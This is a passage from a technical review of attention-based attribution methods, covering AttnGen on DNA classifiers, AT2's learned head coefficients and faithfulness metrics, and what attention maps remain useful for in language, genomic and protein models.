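Researchers can try to train a network to rely on the positions its map highlights, instead of checking the map afterwards. *AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) tests this on a convolutional network that distinguishes human from roundworm DNA in 200-letter sequences. During training, the method scores every position, masks those with the lowest scores, and penalises the network if its prediction changes.

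Accuracy was 96.73% with 10% of positions masked, compared with 95.88% when the masked positions were random and 95.83% with ordinary training. The differences are small and come from a single random seed, so the improvement may not be reliable.

AttnGen's scores also aren't attention in the usual sense, because the method averages the 128 numbers that represent each letter and applies softmax to these averages. As the formula is written, the method computes each score before the network processes any neighbouring letters, so every A in a sequence gets the same weight, whether or not it is in a motif.

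The test meant to support AttnGen's scores ranks positions by gradient, not by the scores themselves. Masking the top 10 positions lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 82.4%, but accuracy came close to the chance level of 50% only after 150 of the 200 positions were masked. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi interpret the drop as evidence that the network depends on a relatively small subset of positions. However, they give no figures for masking random positions, and losing three-quarters of a sequence would harm almost any classifier. The result doesn't show whether training made AttnGen's scores faithful.

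### Learning how to combine the attention weights

AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses perturbations to find out which heads to trust. For a part of the input s, its score is

score(s) = Σ θ_h a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that the output positions place on s in head h, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. An ordinary averaged map is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

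To learn the coefficients, the researchers block attention to random sets of tokens in 2,000 texts, 32 times per text. Each set contains half the tokens on average. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict how the blocking changes the probability of the model's original answer. Training takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as a single run.

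They measured faithfulness in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the k highest-scoring parts are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the correlation between the measured results of removing random sets of parts and the results predicted by adding up the scores. The LDS is the stricter test of a whole map because it also penalises errors among parts with low scores.

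AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both measures. Its advantage over averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where the averaged map was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that both measures are based on likelihood and do not assess whether the answer is correct. This is not a problem for measuring faithfulness, since a faithful map should explain wrong answers too.

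The evidence on long inputs is limited. One of the four tasks with supplied texts used Wikipedia articles of up to 20,000 characters, but the main results are averages over all four, so they don't show whether the scores become less accurate with distance. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It uses the attention weights from every head to predict the effect of blocking the model's attention to a region. With 32 layers of 36 heads, each region has 1,152 features. The training examples include only correct answers, so the estimates may be less reliable when the model is wrong.

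Learned coefficients can't correct for relays. In the two-layer relay example, the read-out's attention to the source is zero in both layers, so AT2, unlike rollout, would give the source a score of zero whatever coefficients it learned.

AT2's published tests cover only language models. Applied to Enformer, the method would let researchers learn a separate set of 88 coefficients for each track, and so draw a different map for each cell type. They would still have to test the method on genes left out of training, separately for each range of distances.

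### What attention maps remain good for

Attention maps take little compute to produce, so they can help researchers decide what to test first. Altering the five highest peaks 25 times each takes 125 runs of Enformer, compared with about 2,450 for the whole input. This saves work only if the peaks fall in influential regions more often than the nearest candidate enhancers do. Researchers can check this by running full scans on a sample of genes.

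The weights are also useful for learning what a particular head attends to, rather than explaining a whole prediction. In one example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the length of a player's field goals. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three distances in the text, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words. Researchers used the same kind of inspection to find heads in protein models that track contacts. Removing a head's values then shows whether the model depends on what the head attends to, as it did for the methionine head in ESM2-8M.
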